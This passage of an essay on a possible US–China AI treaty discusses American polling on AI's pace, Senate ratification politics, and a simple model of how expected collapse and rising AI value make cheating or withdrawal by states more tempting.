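In September 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP. Some may think so because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, and this answer doesn't show whether they would accept a treaty with China, or a slower pace at home if China refused one.

A Gallup survey from spring 2025 comes closer to measuring the trade-off between safety and speed. About 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But the question was about national rules. Support for a treaty could fall if people heard about foreign inspectors in American data centres, or rise if they learned that China would have to admit inspectors too.

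Public support may not be enough for the US to join a treaty. The Senate must approve it by two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Democrats will have at least 56 seats from January, so they could need as many as 11 Republican votes. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. Its opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests, and AI treaties would raise much stronger doubts about whether violations could be detected.

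A president can avoid this vote by making a political agreement, as Biden did in Lima. Congress can also approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on long-range missiles. An agreement without the Senate's consent is easier to reach, but other countries may expect the next president to abandon it. China's leaders face no comparable vote, because the legislature that ratifies China's treaties follows the Communist Party.

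### Why a party might leave

If members expect a treaty to fail, their expectation can help cause its failure. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a state, and the state would lose only these benefits if it were caught cheating. If the treaty has a 20% chance of collapsing each year for other reasons, the benefits total 10/0.2 = 50 on average. If the chance is 50%, they total only 20. With *G* = 100, this raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 67% to 83%. Each member's doubts therefore give the others more reason to cheat or prepare to leave.

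Progress in AI would also strain a treaty. If a forbidden model became four times as valuable while the penalty stayed at 50, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 67% to 89%. A treaty that was stable when states signed it could become unstable, even if every state had complied, unless inspections improved or penalties rose as fast as the technology advanced.

A state can also leave openly, by giving notice. Its rivals then learn that the race has resumed and can restart their own projects, so leaving mainly benefits a state that expects to stay ahead. At present that is more likely to be the United States, because it has more advanced chips. American presidents have withdrawn from several treaties, including the INF Treaty, without asking the Senate. Chinese negotiators may therefore worry more about the United States keeping its chips and withdrawing at a favourable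 moment than about it cheating.
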